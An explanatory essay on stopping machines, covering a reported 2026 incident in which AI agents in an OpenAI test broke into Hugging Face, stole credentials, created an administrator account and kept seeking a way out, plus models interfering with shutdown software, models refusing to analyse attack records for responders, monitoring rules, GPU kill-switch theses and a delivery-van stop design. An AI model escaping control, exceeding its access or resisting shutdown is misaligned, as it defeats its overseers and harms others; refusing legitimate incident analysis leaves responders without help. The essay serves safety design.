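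According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion into its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 July onwards, an average of 75 to 90 every half hour, depending on when on 13 July the access ended.

The last few hours still mattered, because the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems after the alert. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. They gained full control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A shutdown within an hour of the alert would have come before all three actions.

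The missed opportunity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, was larger. Staff had traced suspicious network activity to the test and knew that the agents were exchanging messages through the shared service. The test served no customers, so stopping it would have wasted little more than computing time (S in the decision rule), and even a modest p would have justified doing so.

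The restart on 7 July was a failure of the last link, staying stopped. Staff had rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they knew about. Another team had noticed the agents' communication in late May, but the people leading the response did not know how significant it was. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. A worker must inspect a factory robot before resetting it. The equivalent inspection here would have included asking why the agents kept looking for a way out.

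House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) criticised OpenAI on 31 July for apparently failing to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas who had led a request for OpenAI's logs, complained that the company had not released them. He also noted that the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the final alert and the response to it.

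### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's new procedure. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and watch their actions. The most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers at any hour. These staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

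The default matters more than the number of minutes. In June, the tests continued because nobody decided to stop them. Now they stop unless somebody finds a reason to continue, and there was no such reason on 27 June because the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a system that, much like a heartbeat, would end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

Stopping an agent after a dangerous action can take longer than 30 minutes. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) stresses that verifying an alert and stopping an agent are separate steps, and that OpenAI has given no figure for the whole process. The technical report adds another step, a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. If notification and verification each take 30 minutes, an agent could act for an hour after detection, plus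 however long the stop takes. At the average pace of the July intrusion, it would take about 150 to 180 actions in that hour.

Staff also have to know what to stop. The alert on 19 July was about unusual use of credentials, and OpenAI traced it to a particular test only later. The company is developing tools to find and halt tests by type, agent or task. Without them, staff would have to stop far more than necessary to obey the 30-minute rule.

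OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the company improved its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the same incident. A fairer test would use agents that misbehave in ways the monitors' designers have not seen.

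For tests, OpenAI could go further and pause first, then verify the alert, as Polish railways do after a radio-stop signal. If 20 false alerts a day each paused one test for half an hour, the company would lose ten hours of testing a day, spread across many runs. Pausing a public model over a false alarm would interrupt every customer, so it makes more sense to verify first or restrict only the account concerned.

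OpenAI told Congress in a letter dated 31 August that engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters account in The Indian Express (*OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*). Congressman Greg Casar's office made the letter public on 2 September in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The company says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but it has given no date.

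An automatic stop removes the verification delay, but it is wrong whenever the detector is wrong. It also doesn't settle who decides whether a stopped model may return. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

### A stop built into the chip

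Models have sometimes interfered with software meant to shut them down. This is one reason two Princeton students tried to put the shutdown mechanism in hardware for their senior theses, both submitted in April 2026. Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a small circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a command. The circuit checks this 64-byte message against a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject repeated messages. It detects the message in the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point invisible to the operating system and the model. No software command can switch the circuit off.

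Forzani built the circuit into two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, at register-transfer level (RTL), a detailed description of a chip's logic that engineers can simulate before the chip is made. In tests, the circuit accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones, and switched the GPU off and on as intended. The message checker would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Each check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under a microsecond on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. OpenAI's 30-minute window is about two billion times longer. The hardware would make a shutdown harder to evade once somebody had decided on it, but it would remove almost none of the delay seen in July, which came from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

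The message still has to reach the chip through a computer whose software may be hostile. Forzani's scheme hides the message in ordinary-looking sentences that only a language model can decode. But the sentences are statistically unusual enough for software to detect, and the decoding looks different from normal inference. Forzani leaves both problems for future work. The scheme also puts a trained model between the command and the halted machine, so the stop path is no longer non-learned. A separate wire from the monitor to the circuit would avoid that, but this would require changing the server as well as the chip.

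The design also isn't fail-safe, because a GPU that never receives the message keeps running. Engineers could instead make each GPU stop unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. But if the system that issues the permission failed, every data centre could stop at once.

In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) looked for a way to slow a model down. A GPU has a small, fast shared memory divided into banks that can work at the same time. With fewer banks, less data can pass through at once, so calculations take longer. Malek used a GPU simulator to cut different parts of the memory system and found that removing shared memory banks effectively limited performance. She then designed and evaluated an RTL mechanism that removes banks while the chip is running.

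If a GPU had 32 banks and the mechanism left four working, the shared memory could deliver at most an eighth as much data per second. A program that rarely uses shared memory would slow down much less. An agent slowed to an eighth of its speed would take about ten actions in OpenAI's 30-minute window, instead of 75 to 90. This would give staff more time to investigate while customers still got slow answers, much as slowing a suspect car gives its operator more time. But a slowed agent can still take a harmful action, and a single one can be enough to cause harm.

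Both theses show that such circuits can work in a design, but a large company would need them in most of its chips. GPUs already in use have no such circuit, and a model could keep running on any of them with enough memory. A switch in the chip also stops everything else running there, which could include another customer's programs or the backup meant to replace the model.

### When hospitals, factories and vehicles lose the model

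Stopping a test early harms nobody, but stopping a model that thousands of organisations use could harm people far from any data centre. The extent of the harm depends on what the model was doing. In a chemical plant, a model might suggest a reactor's temperature while a conventional controller maintains it. If the model stops, the controller can hold the last suggested temperature while staff take over. If the model operates the cooling valves itself, the plant needs fixed logic that can cool the reactor and shut it down in the right order.

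Shutting down a model in a data centre will not disrupt a vehicle that runs its own copy on board, nor will it stop that copy. Vehicles that rely on the data centre for answers may stop in traffic, and a whole fleet may do so at once. In a hospital, losing a model that drafts letters is a nuisance, but losing one that sorts emergency patients by urgency could delay treatment for somebody having a stroke.

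Good backups reduce the harm from a sudden stop, which lets officials shut down a model on much weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 hospitals use a model to sort emergency patients, and that a sudden stop causes an average of 0.01 serious injuries at each hospital without a working backup. The expected number of serious injuries from stopping, S, is 20 if no hospital has a backup and 1 if 95% of them do. If a faulty model would cause 100 serious injuries by continuing to run, and a healthy one almost none, officials should stop the model when the probability of a fault exceeds about 20% without the backups, or about 1% with them.

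The Act refers to two kinds of backup: a separate system and an earlier version of the same model. An earlier version is convenient because it uses the same connections and can usually run on the same chips. But it may have the same fault. In July, OpenAI stopped work on both the model that led the intrusion and models derived from it. An earlier version may also behave differently enough to break a hospital's software, unless the hospital has tried it beforehand.

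A model from another supplier is less likely to share the fault. Hugging Face had to change suppliers during the July emergency, though the cause was refusals rather than a shutdown. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face's responders first asked Fable 5 and another Anthropic model to analyse the attack records, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands. The responders then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They were AI specialists and could switch quickly, but a small hospital would need a contract and a tested connection in place before the emergency.

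The Act places its duties on the AI company, which cannot prepare a hospital's staff to work without its model. The Act requires the company to notify users of an order as soon as practicable, but not before the stop takes effect. A nurse might learn of the order only when the model stops responding. If the danger allows it, the company could first refuse new sessions, let urgent sessions already running finish, and then stop the rest.

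Customers also need their own way to stop a model that misbehaves in their systems when its maker has not acted. Goryachev points out that a customer can revoke an agent's credentials and take it offline locally, but has no authority over the model itself. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed AI INSIGHT Act, under which CISA would help US federal agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit the agents' access and shut them off. A local stop affects only one organisation, so S is much smaller than when officials stop the model for everyone.

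A hospital can test both its local stop and its backup by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra staff on duty. If patients wait longer, the hospital can fix the problem before somebody else turns the model off without warning.

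## What the cases share, and a stop path designed from them

The table compares the stops in the earlier sections. Robots and trains each have two rows because machines of the same kind can react very differently to a stop.

| Machine | What the stop removes | What the machine does next | Who can send it | On lost link | How it failed or can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Motor power | Brakes hold it still | Any worker near a button | Stops, if the button is wireless | An inactive wireless button does nothing |
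| Walking robot | Motor power | Usually falls | Any worker near a button | Falls, under the factory rule | The fall can injure someone |
| Stolen GM car | Engine power | Coasts, then creeps at 3–5 mph | OnStar, at police request | Keeps going | One car ran into bushes; stops took minutes |
| Car in a police chase | Rear tyres' grip (in a PIT) | Spins and slides | An officer driving alongside | Needs no link | Deaths, especially at high speed |
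| Financed car | Current to the starter | Stays parked | The lender, or anyone with its password | Still starts, if the relay is closed by default | At least 7,500 wrongful disablings |
| Polish train | Air that holds the brakes off | Stops on the track | Anyone with a suitable radio | Keeps going | False signals stopped dozens of trains |
| Iron ore train | Contact along the brake cable | Stops on the track | Nobody has to | Stops by itself | Brakes released after an hour |
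| Predator drone | Fuel | Glides down | The pilot | Flies a stored route | The cut also disabled the restart |
| Rocket | Thrust, often the tanks too | Breaks up and falls | A safety officer or onboard computer | Onboard version still acts | Starship broke up about 40 seconds late or more |
| Robotaxi | Often nothing directly; the software gets a request to park | Stops in its lane or pulls over | The company | Depends on the design | One dragged a pedestrian; at least 100 blocked traffic |
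| Large AI model | Inference, access or power | Jobs it started continue | The company | Usually keeps running | Alert came after 11 days; staff missed a copy |

In most rows, the mechanism did what its designers intended, including the ore train's brakes, which released when they were designed to. The harm usually occurred because the wrong person sent the command, nobody noticed the fault in time, the machine stopped in a bad place, or it started moving again. A designer who improves only the stop mechanism will miss most of these problems. The table can't show how common each failure is, because stops that work without incident rarely make the news.

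Several of the worst failures happened because the stop or its backup shared a part with the system it was meant to protect against. The ore train's backup needed the same cable as its brakes. The drone's restart needed electricity that the dead engine no longer supplied. The robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over using the same perception system that had just misjudged the impact.

The number of people who can send the command also matters. Almost any Polish train driver can stop a train immediately, but pranksters can too. OnStar's checks make false stops much less likely, but they take minutes. A designer can ease this conflict by offering several commands and giving the most people access to the ones that do the least harm if misused.

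### A delivery van at 15 m/s

In this example, a trained model drives an electric delivery van through a city at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) with nobody on board. If the stop only cut propulsion, the van would roll for roughly 110 to 225 m, so the stop must also brake. Braking at 3 m/s² takes five seconds and 37.5 m.

The van needs a stop-command receiver separate from the AI computer's mobile connection, with its own antenna and preferably access to two networks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supplied a separate receiver to teams in its Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a 9-gram radio with a different encryption key for each team, so that a stop command for one team's robots would not halt another's.

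In other respects, the van needs the opposite of that design. The receiver took its power from the robot and signalled a stop by raising the voltage on a pin. A low voltage meant normal operation, so a dead receiver or a broken wire could produce the same signal as normal operation. The team's own equipment had to read the pin and stop the robot within 30 seconds, during which the van would travel 450 m.

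These choices were reasonable for DARPA's purpose of letting staff enter the course safely after a run. Teams also had to provide their own wireless stop and a button on each robot. On the van, the receiver should instead supply a current that cuts out when the receiver gets a stop command, loses power or comes loose.

A safety controller reads the receiver, the wheel speed, the brake pressure and the emergency buttons on the outside of the van. Its two small processors run fixed programs and compare their results, and the controller stops the van if the results differ. The AI computer can send the controller measurements and a proposed path but cannot change its programs. Technicians update those programs by cable in the depot, so an intruder on the mobile network cannot replace them.

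The controller and receiver also have their own battery. If they use 10 watts in total, a 40 watt-hour battery will run them for four hours, which should give a recovery crew time to arrive. The brakes and steering need much more power, but only for the few seconds before the van stops.

### A relay that the AI computer can open but not hold closed

The van's motors get power through a contactor. The current that holds it closed passes through four relay contacts in series, one each for the receiver, the safety controller, the outside buttons and the AI computer. If any of them opens, the contactor opens and the motors lose power. The AI computer can therefore stop the van, but it can't restore power while another contact is open.

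Nagle (2003) described a similar chain in *Emergency stop system*, a preliminary note for a team entering DARPA's Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Before the computer could drive, the team had to release three large emergency buttons and enable the radio stop, and the computer had to close a relay of its own. If the chain broke, the throttle dropped to idle, the ignition switched off and the brakes came on.

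A frozen computer can leave an output switched on, which would keep its relay closed. The van's AI computer should therefore send a pulse every tenth of a second, and its contact should open when the pulses stop. The pulses have to come from the program that drives the van, since a separate program could keep sending them after the driving program had crashed. Even then, the pulses show only that the driving program is running, and it could still be driving badly.

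Cutting power to the motors doesn't stop a faulty AI computer from steering. With full steering on a dry road, a van at 15 m/s can move about 3.5 m sideways in one second, enough to leave its lane. In Nagle's design, the main relay also switched the brake actuator from the computer's controller directly to the battery. The van needs similar changeover contacts for steering and brakes. When the contacts switch, a second computer takes control and follows the last stored stopping path.

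Nagle's brake depended on the battery, so a broken battery cable would have stopped the engine but left the brake without power. The failure analysis in the note also lists the brake actuator, its relay, the pressure switch and the circuit breaker as essential parts with no backup.

The van can avoid this weakness by using two kinds of brake. Ordinary brakes slow it under control, then spring-applied brakes hold it still without power. The spring brakes normally wait until the van has slowed because applying them at full speed might lock the wheels on a wet road. To detect failed ordinary brakes, the controller checks the wheel speed one second after braking starts, when the van should have slowed by about 3 m/s. If it has slowed by less than half that, the controller applies the spring brakes immediately. If the controller relied only on a seven-second timer, as in a simple version of a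 factory drive's controlled stop, a van with failed ordinary brakes could travel 105 m before the spring brakes engaged. The speed check cuts that to about 15 m.

### Slow, pause and disable

Three commands give the operator more choice than a single stop command, which would force her to either let a faulty van keep driving or leave it blocking the road until a crew comes.

| Command | What happens | Who can end it |
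|---|---|---|
| Slow | The safety controller limits the van to 5 m/s | The remote operator |
| Pause | The second computer stops the van along the stored path and holds the brakes | The remote operator, after checking the scene |
| Disable | Motor power goes off at once, the van brakes along the stored path, and the spring brakes engage | A person at the van |

At 5 m/s, the van has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 15 m/s, and it can stop in about 4 m. But the AI computer is still driving. If the van doesn't slow as expected, for example when going downhill, the controller pauses it.

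DARPA used similar commands in its 2007 Urban Challenge, in which 11 full-size driverless vehicles shared the streets of a former air base in California. A chase car followed each one. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues write in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* that the chase car's driver could pause the driverless vehicle by radio and later release it. In extreme cases, the driver could disable the vehicle, which killed its engine and left the team to recover it.

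Pausing was particularly useful when vehicles got in each other's way. Cornell University's car, Skynet, pulled out to pass a queue and met another driverless car coming the other way. DARPA paused both, then released the other car so it could drive past. DARPA did the same when a second car approached Skynet soon afterwards. Disabling the cars would have left them blocking the road.

A paused car can also create a new hazard. DARPA paused one car, Knight Rider, in its lane so that a faster one, Ben, could overtake it. Ben's software could not handle a stopped car in the lane Ben was about to enter, and Ben began to merge into Knight Rider. DARPA paused Ben just in time. A delivery company should therefore test how its vans behave around a paused van, since they all run the same software.

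Restarting after a pause can also fail. In the 2004 Grand Challenge, the organisers paused one vehicle to let a recovery truck pass. When the paused vehicle tried to set off again, it got stuck on a football-sized rock, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). It had covered six miles of a 142-mile course.

These races make remote stopping look more effective than it would be in ordinary use, because a person who could see the road followed right behind each vehicle. Even so, Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions and five close calls in six hours. In one of the collisions, between the cars Caroline and Talos, DARPA paused the cars only after they had touched. Delivery company operators who each watch several vans on screens would probably react more slowly.

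The stop path should also avoid punishing people for using it. In ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025), the draft rules for the 2026 European Land Robot Trials, an assistant walks with each vehicle and must stop it in an emergency. Yet every stop lowers the team's evaluation, which gives the assistant a reason to wait. A company that ranks its operators by how few vans they stop would create the same problem.

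### Releasing the latch

After a Disable command, a person has to turn a key on the van before it can move again. That person can first look around and underneath the van, a check that might have spared the woman in San Francisco the second part of her injuries. As on the factory machines that ISO (2015) covers, turning the key does not restart the van, and the remote operator has to give a separate start command.

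The latch must also hold when power is lost and restored. DARPA's receiver for underground robots latched after a stop command, but restarting it returned it to normal operation, and so could a message over its data connection. If the van had such a latch, a loose cable could cancel a stop by briefly cutting the receiver's power. A faulty AI computer with access to the data connection might cancel it too. A mechanical latch stays in its stopped position when power is lost or restored.

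A local release requires somebody to travel to the van, which may stand in traffic for 20 minutes or more. The operator should therefore prefer Pause if she can see enough to rule out an injured person and doesn't suspect a serious fault. Recovery crews also need a way to tow the van with its spring brakes on. ELROB requires wheeled and tracked vehicles over 75 kg to have a mechanism that lets their wheels or tracks turn freely for towing. On the van, this should be a manual release beside the key that the AI computer cannot operate.

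### What to borrow from driverless mining machines

Driverless mining trucks and loaders work in zones with controlled access. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the safety standard ISO 17757, requires a way to stop each machine from a safe distance. If a remote control system supervises the machines, its operator must have an all-stop that halts every machine under their control. Where the risk assessment shows a need, a separate remote stop lets somebody on the ground halt every machine within range. The current edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), was last confirmed in 2024.

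An all-stop suits a mine because the road belongs to the operator and the other traffic can wait. On public streets, it could repeat what happened in Wuhan, so a delivery company should stop its vans in stages unless the danger is extreme. A handheld stop is more useful to a delivery company because a crew member or police officer beside the van could stop it by short-range radio when the mobile network was down. It also needs enough range. A 2020 edition of the rules of IGVC, a competition for driverless ground vehicles, requires a wireless stop to work from at least 100 feet (30 m), but a van at 15 m/s covers that distance in two seconds.

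Anyone in the street should be able to use the van's outside buttons. Pressing one should disable the van, because the person may have seen somebody underneath it. Pranksters will sometimes press them, and the company will have to send someone to the van each time. But people can reach a button only when the van is stationary or moving slowly, which limits the harm from a false stop. ELROB's rules require buttons that are easy to press even when the vehicle is moving at walking pace.

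ISO 17757 also recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delays before the brakes respond to a stop command. This is worth copying because braking tests can understate stopping distance. In the 2017 edition, the test of a driverless machine starts when its brake system receives the command, so it leaves out the radio delay. If the van is moving at 15 m/s and its maximum delay is half a second, it travels 7.5 m before braking, which increases its stopping distance from 37.5 m to 45 m.

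The standard includes a mode in which the machine will not move unless somebody on board intervenes, and the machine must show when it is in this mode. A light wired to the van's latch would similarly show a firefighter that the van was safe to approach. The light should go out if the wiring fails, because wrongly indicating that the van is safe is worse than giving no indication.

The IGVC competition's rules are stricter about software, requiring stops to be "hardware based and not controlled through software". The van cannot fully meet that standard, because its receiver needs a program to check signatures and its controller needs one to follow the stored path. Both programs are fixed and small enough to test thoroughly, and the outside buttons can cut motor power without software.

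### How many missed signals should stop the van

The control centre sends the van a heartbeat signal ten times a second. If the van stopped whenever it missed one signal, brief interference would stop it constantly, but if it waited until it had missed many, it would travel a long way with nobody able to stop it remotely.

Let p be the probability of losing a signal and k the number of consecutive losses that triggers a stop. If losses are independent, the average number of signals until a spurious stop is:

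(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) × pᵏ)

With 1% of signals lost, the results are:

| Losses before a stop | Average time between spurious stops | Distance travelled at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 hours | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 2,800 hours | 6 m |
| 5 | 280,000 hours | 7.5 m |

A fleet of 1,000 vans would have about 36 spurious stops an hour with the three-loss rule, but only about one every 12 days with the five-loss rule. That reduction seems well worth three more metres of travel.

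Unfortunately, radio signals don't fail independently. A lorry or a bridge that blocks one signal will probably block the next, which comes only a tenth of a second later. Let c be the probability of losing a signal when the previous one was lost. The average number of signals between spurious stops then becomes roughly:

1 / (p × (1 − c) × cᵏ⁻¹)

If c is also 1%, this gives the same results as before. If c is 50% and the average loss is still 1%, the three-loss rule stops the van every 80 seconds and the five-loss rule about every five minutes. The earlier estimate of one spurious stop in 32 years was wrong by a factor of about three million, although it used the correct average loss rate.

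Long gaps are worse. A van driving under a 30 m bridge may lose its signal for two seconds, or 20 heartbeats, and both rules would stop it every time this happened. The company should therefore record every gap on its real routes for several weeks and use those records to set the limits. Using two networks will help only if they don't share masts or lose coverage in the same places.

The van can also respond to a lost link in stages. After three missed signals, it starts slowing at 1 m/s². If the link returns after two seconds, the van has slowed only to about 13 m/s and can speed up again. If the link is still missing after five seconds, the second computer pauses the van. By then it has travelled about 64 m and slowed to 10.3 m/s, and it needs another 18 m to stop. When the link returns, the operator can release the van without sending a crew.

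For those five seconds, nobody can stop the van remotely. It can still stop itself if the AI computer's pulses cease, because those pulses travel by wire, not over the network. The radio heartbeat protects against cases where the van's computers detect no fault but a person sees something alarming.

Some machines can't use a radio heartbeat. Robots in tunnels often lose contact, so DARPA's underground robots stopped only when they received a signal. ELROB warns teams not to expect continuous broadband radio. A heartbeat is practical on a van that stays within network coverage, and at least one buyer has asked for one, in a BidNet Direct tender for a vehicle with electronic controls that specifies a wireless emergency stop "with heartbeat monitoring feature".

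### Two channels that fail together

The van has two channels for stopping after a Disable command. One cuts motor power and applies the spring brakes, while the other uses the second computer and the ordinary brakes. If each fails one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000.

They may not be independent. Water may leak into a box that contains parts of both, or a technician may wire both incorrectly on the same afternoon. Let q be the failure probability of each channel and β the share of failures that affect both. The probability that both fail is approximately:

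βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.01 and β at 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Both channels fail together about one time in 925, nearly 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a machine needs no more than once a year, the levels depend on the average probability that the function fails when needed. Level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, level 2 from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, level 3 from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and level 4 from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000.

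| Design (each channel fails 1 time in 100) | Chance that the stop fails | Level by this figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Two channels, no shared failures | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Two channels, 10% shared | 1 in 925 | 2 |
| Three channels, 10% shared by all | about 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Two channels, 1% shared | about 1 in 5,050 | 3 |

A third channel adds almost nothing, because the shared failures disable it too. Making the two channels less alike helps much more, for example by using processors from different manufacturers, programs written by different teams, and separate boxes and cable routes. Spring brakes and hydraulic brakes also fail for different reasons, although both may press on the same worn discs.

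If 1,000 vans each need an emergency stop once in ten years, the company has about 100 emergencies a year. At these probabilities, the stop would fail about once a year with one channel, once in nine years with two channels that share 10% of their failures, and once in 50 years with two that share 1%.

The failure probability also depends on how often someone tests each channel. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds them, a fault stays hidden for T/2 hours on average, so:

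q ≈ λT / 2

A channel that develops one hidden fault every 100,000 hours has a q of 0.01 if technicians test it every 2,000 hours. If the van tests it every morning, q falls to about 0.00012. The safety controller can run this test before the van leaves the depot by opening each relay in turn, checking that the contactor responds, and briefly running the motor against the brakes. But a daily test won't reveal a mistake that the channel and its test share, such as a wrong pressure limit.

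To claim a level under IEC 61508, engineers must show a low failure probability and also meet the standard's requirements for specifying, programming and checking the system, because a program with a design error fails every time the same conditions arise. If operators use a function more than once a year, as they probably would with Pause, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 2 then allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. ISO 17757 refers to IEC 61508 as one of several standards designers can use, and calls for an "appropriate" performance level without setting a single one for all machines.

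### Testing the van

**Stops at speed.** On a closed track, testers send each command at 5, 10 and 15 m/s, with the van empty and fully loaded, on dry and wet surfaces, and on bends. They measure the distance from the moment the operator presses the button, so the distance includes the radio delay. From 15 m/s, the van should stop within 45 m and stay in its lane. Testers should also disable each braking channel in turn, because a strong channel can hide a weak one when both are working.

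Unlike a rocket, the van survives each trial. Showing a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence takes 2,995 stops without a failure, or about 100 hours at two minutes each. Repeating the same stop in the same dry conditions would reach that number but reveal little about shared failures, so testers should spread the trials across several vans, temperatures and batches of parts.

**Holding on a slope.** Testers disable a fully loaded van on a 15% slope and leave it overnight. During the night, they disconnect the main battery, then the safety battery, and later reconnect both. The van must not roll, and the latch must stay engaged. On this slope, the brakes of a three-tonne van have to resist a pull of about 4,400 newtons. A ten-minute test would have missed the fault on the Australian ore train, whose brakes held for an hour. ELROB also requires an emergency stop to hold a vehicle on a slope,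 and Nagle's note warns that brake pressure may leak away while a vehicle stands.

To test a **jammed link**, testers work in a shielded hall or on a site where they have permission to transmit, since a jammer could disrupt other people's radios. They block one network, then both, for periods from a fifth of a second to several minutes. The van should slow and pause on schedule, and continue normally after a short gap. Testers then replay recorded commands, which the receiver should reject. If the van was already disabled when the jamming began, restoring the link must not release it.

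**Faulty output from the AI computer.** Testers replace the AI computer with a device that can send any signal through the same connectors. The device commands full power and full steering, repeats its last output as if frozen, floods the data connection with messages, falsely reports that the van is stationary, and sends the controller a request to release the latch. During each fault, testers send the Disable command. The van should stop in nearly the same distance as it does with a working computer, and the false steering commands should have no effect once the changeover contacts have switched.

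The device should also supply bad stopping paths, including smooth ones that lead into an obstacle but would pass the controller's fixed checks. Testers should place a soft dummy vehicle on such a path to check whether the van's simple radar makes it brake harder. If the van still hits the dummy, the company has to lower the van's speed or improve the radar before using that kind of stop on a public road.

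The company will update the driving model often. After each update it has to repeat the path tests, because the model produces the paths, but it can skip the slope test and most of the relay tests, because the parts they test don't contain the model. If an engineer changes a connector or a message between the two computers, the company has to repeat all the faulty-output tests, even if the driving model is the same.
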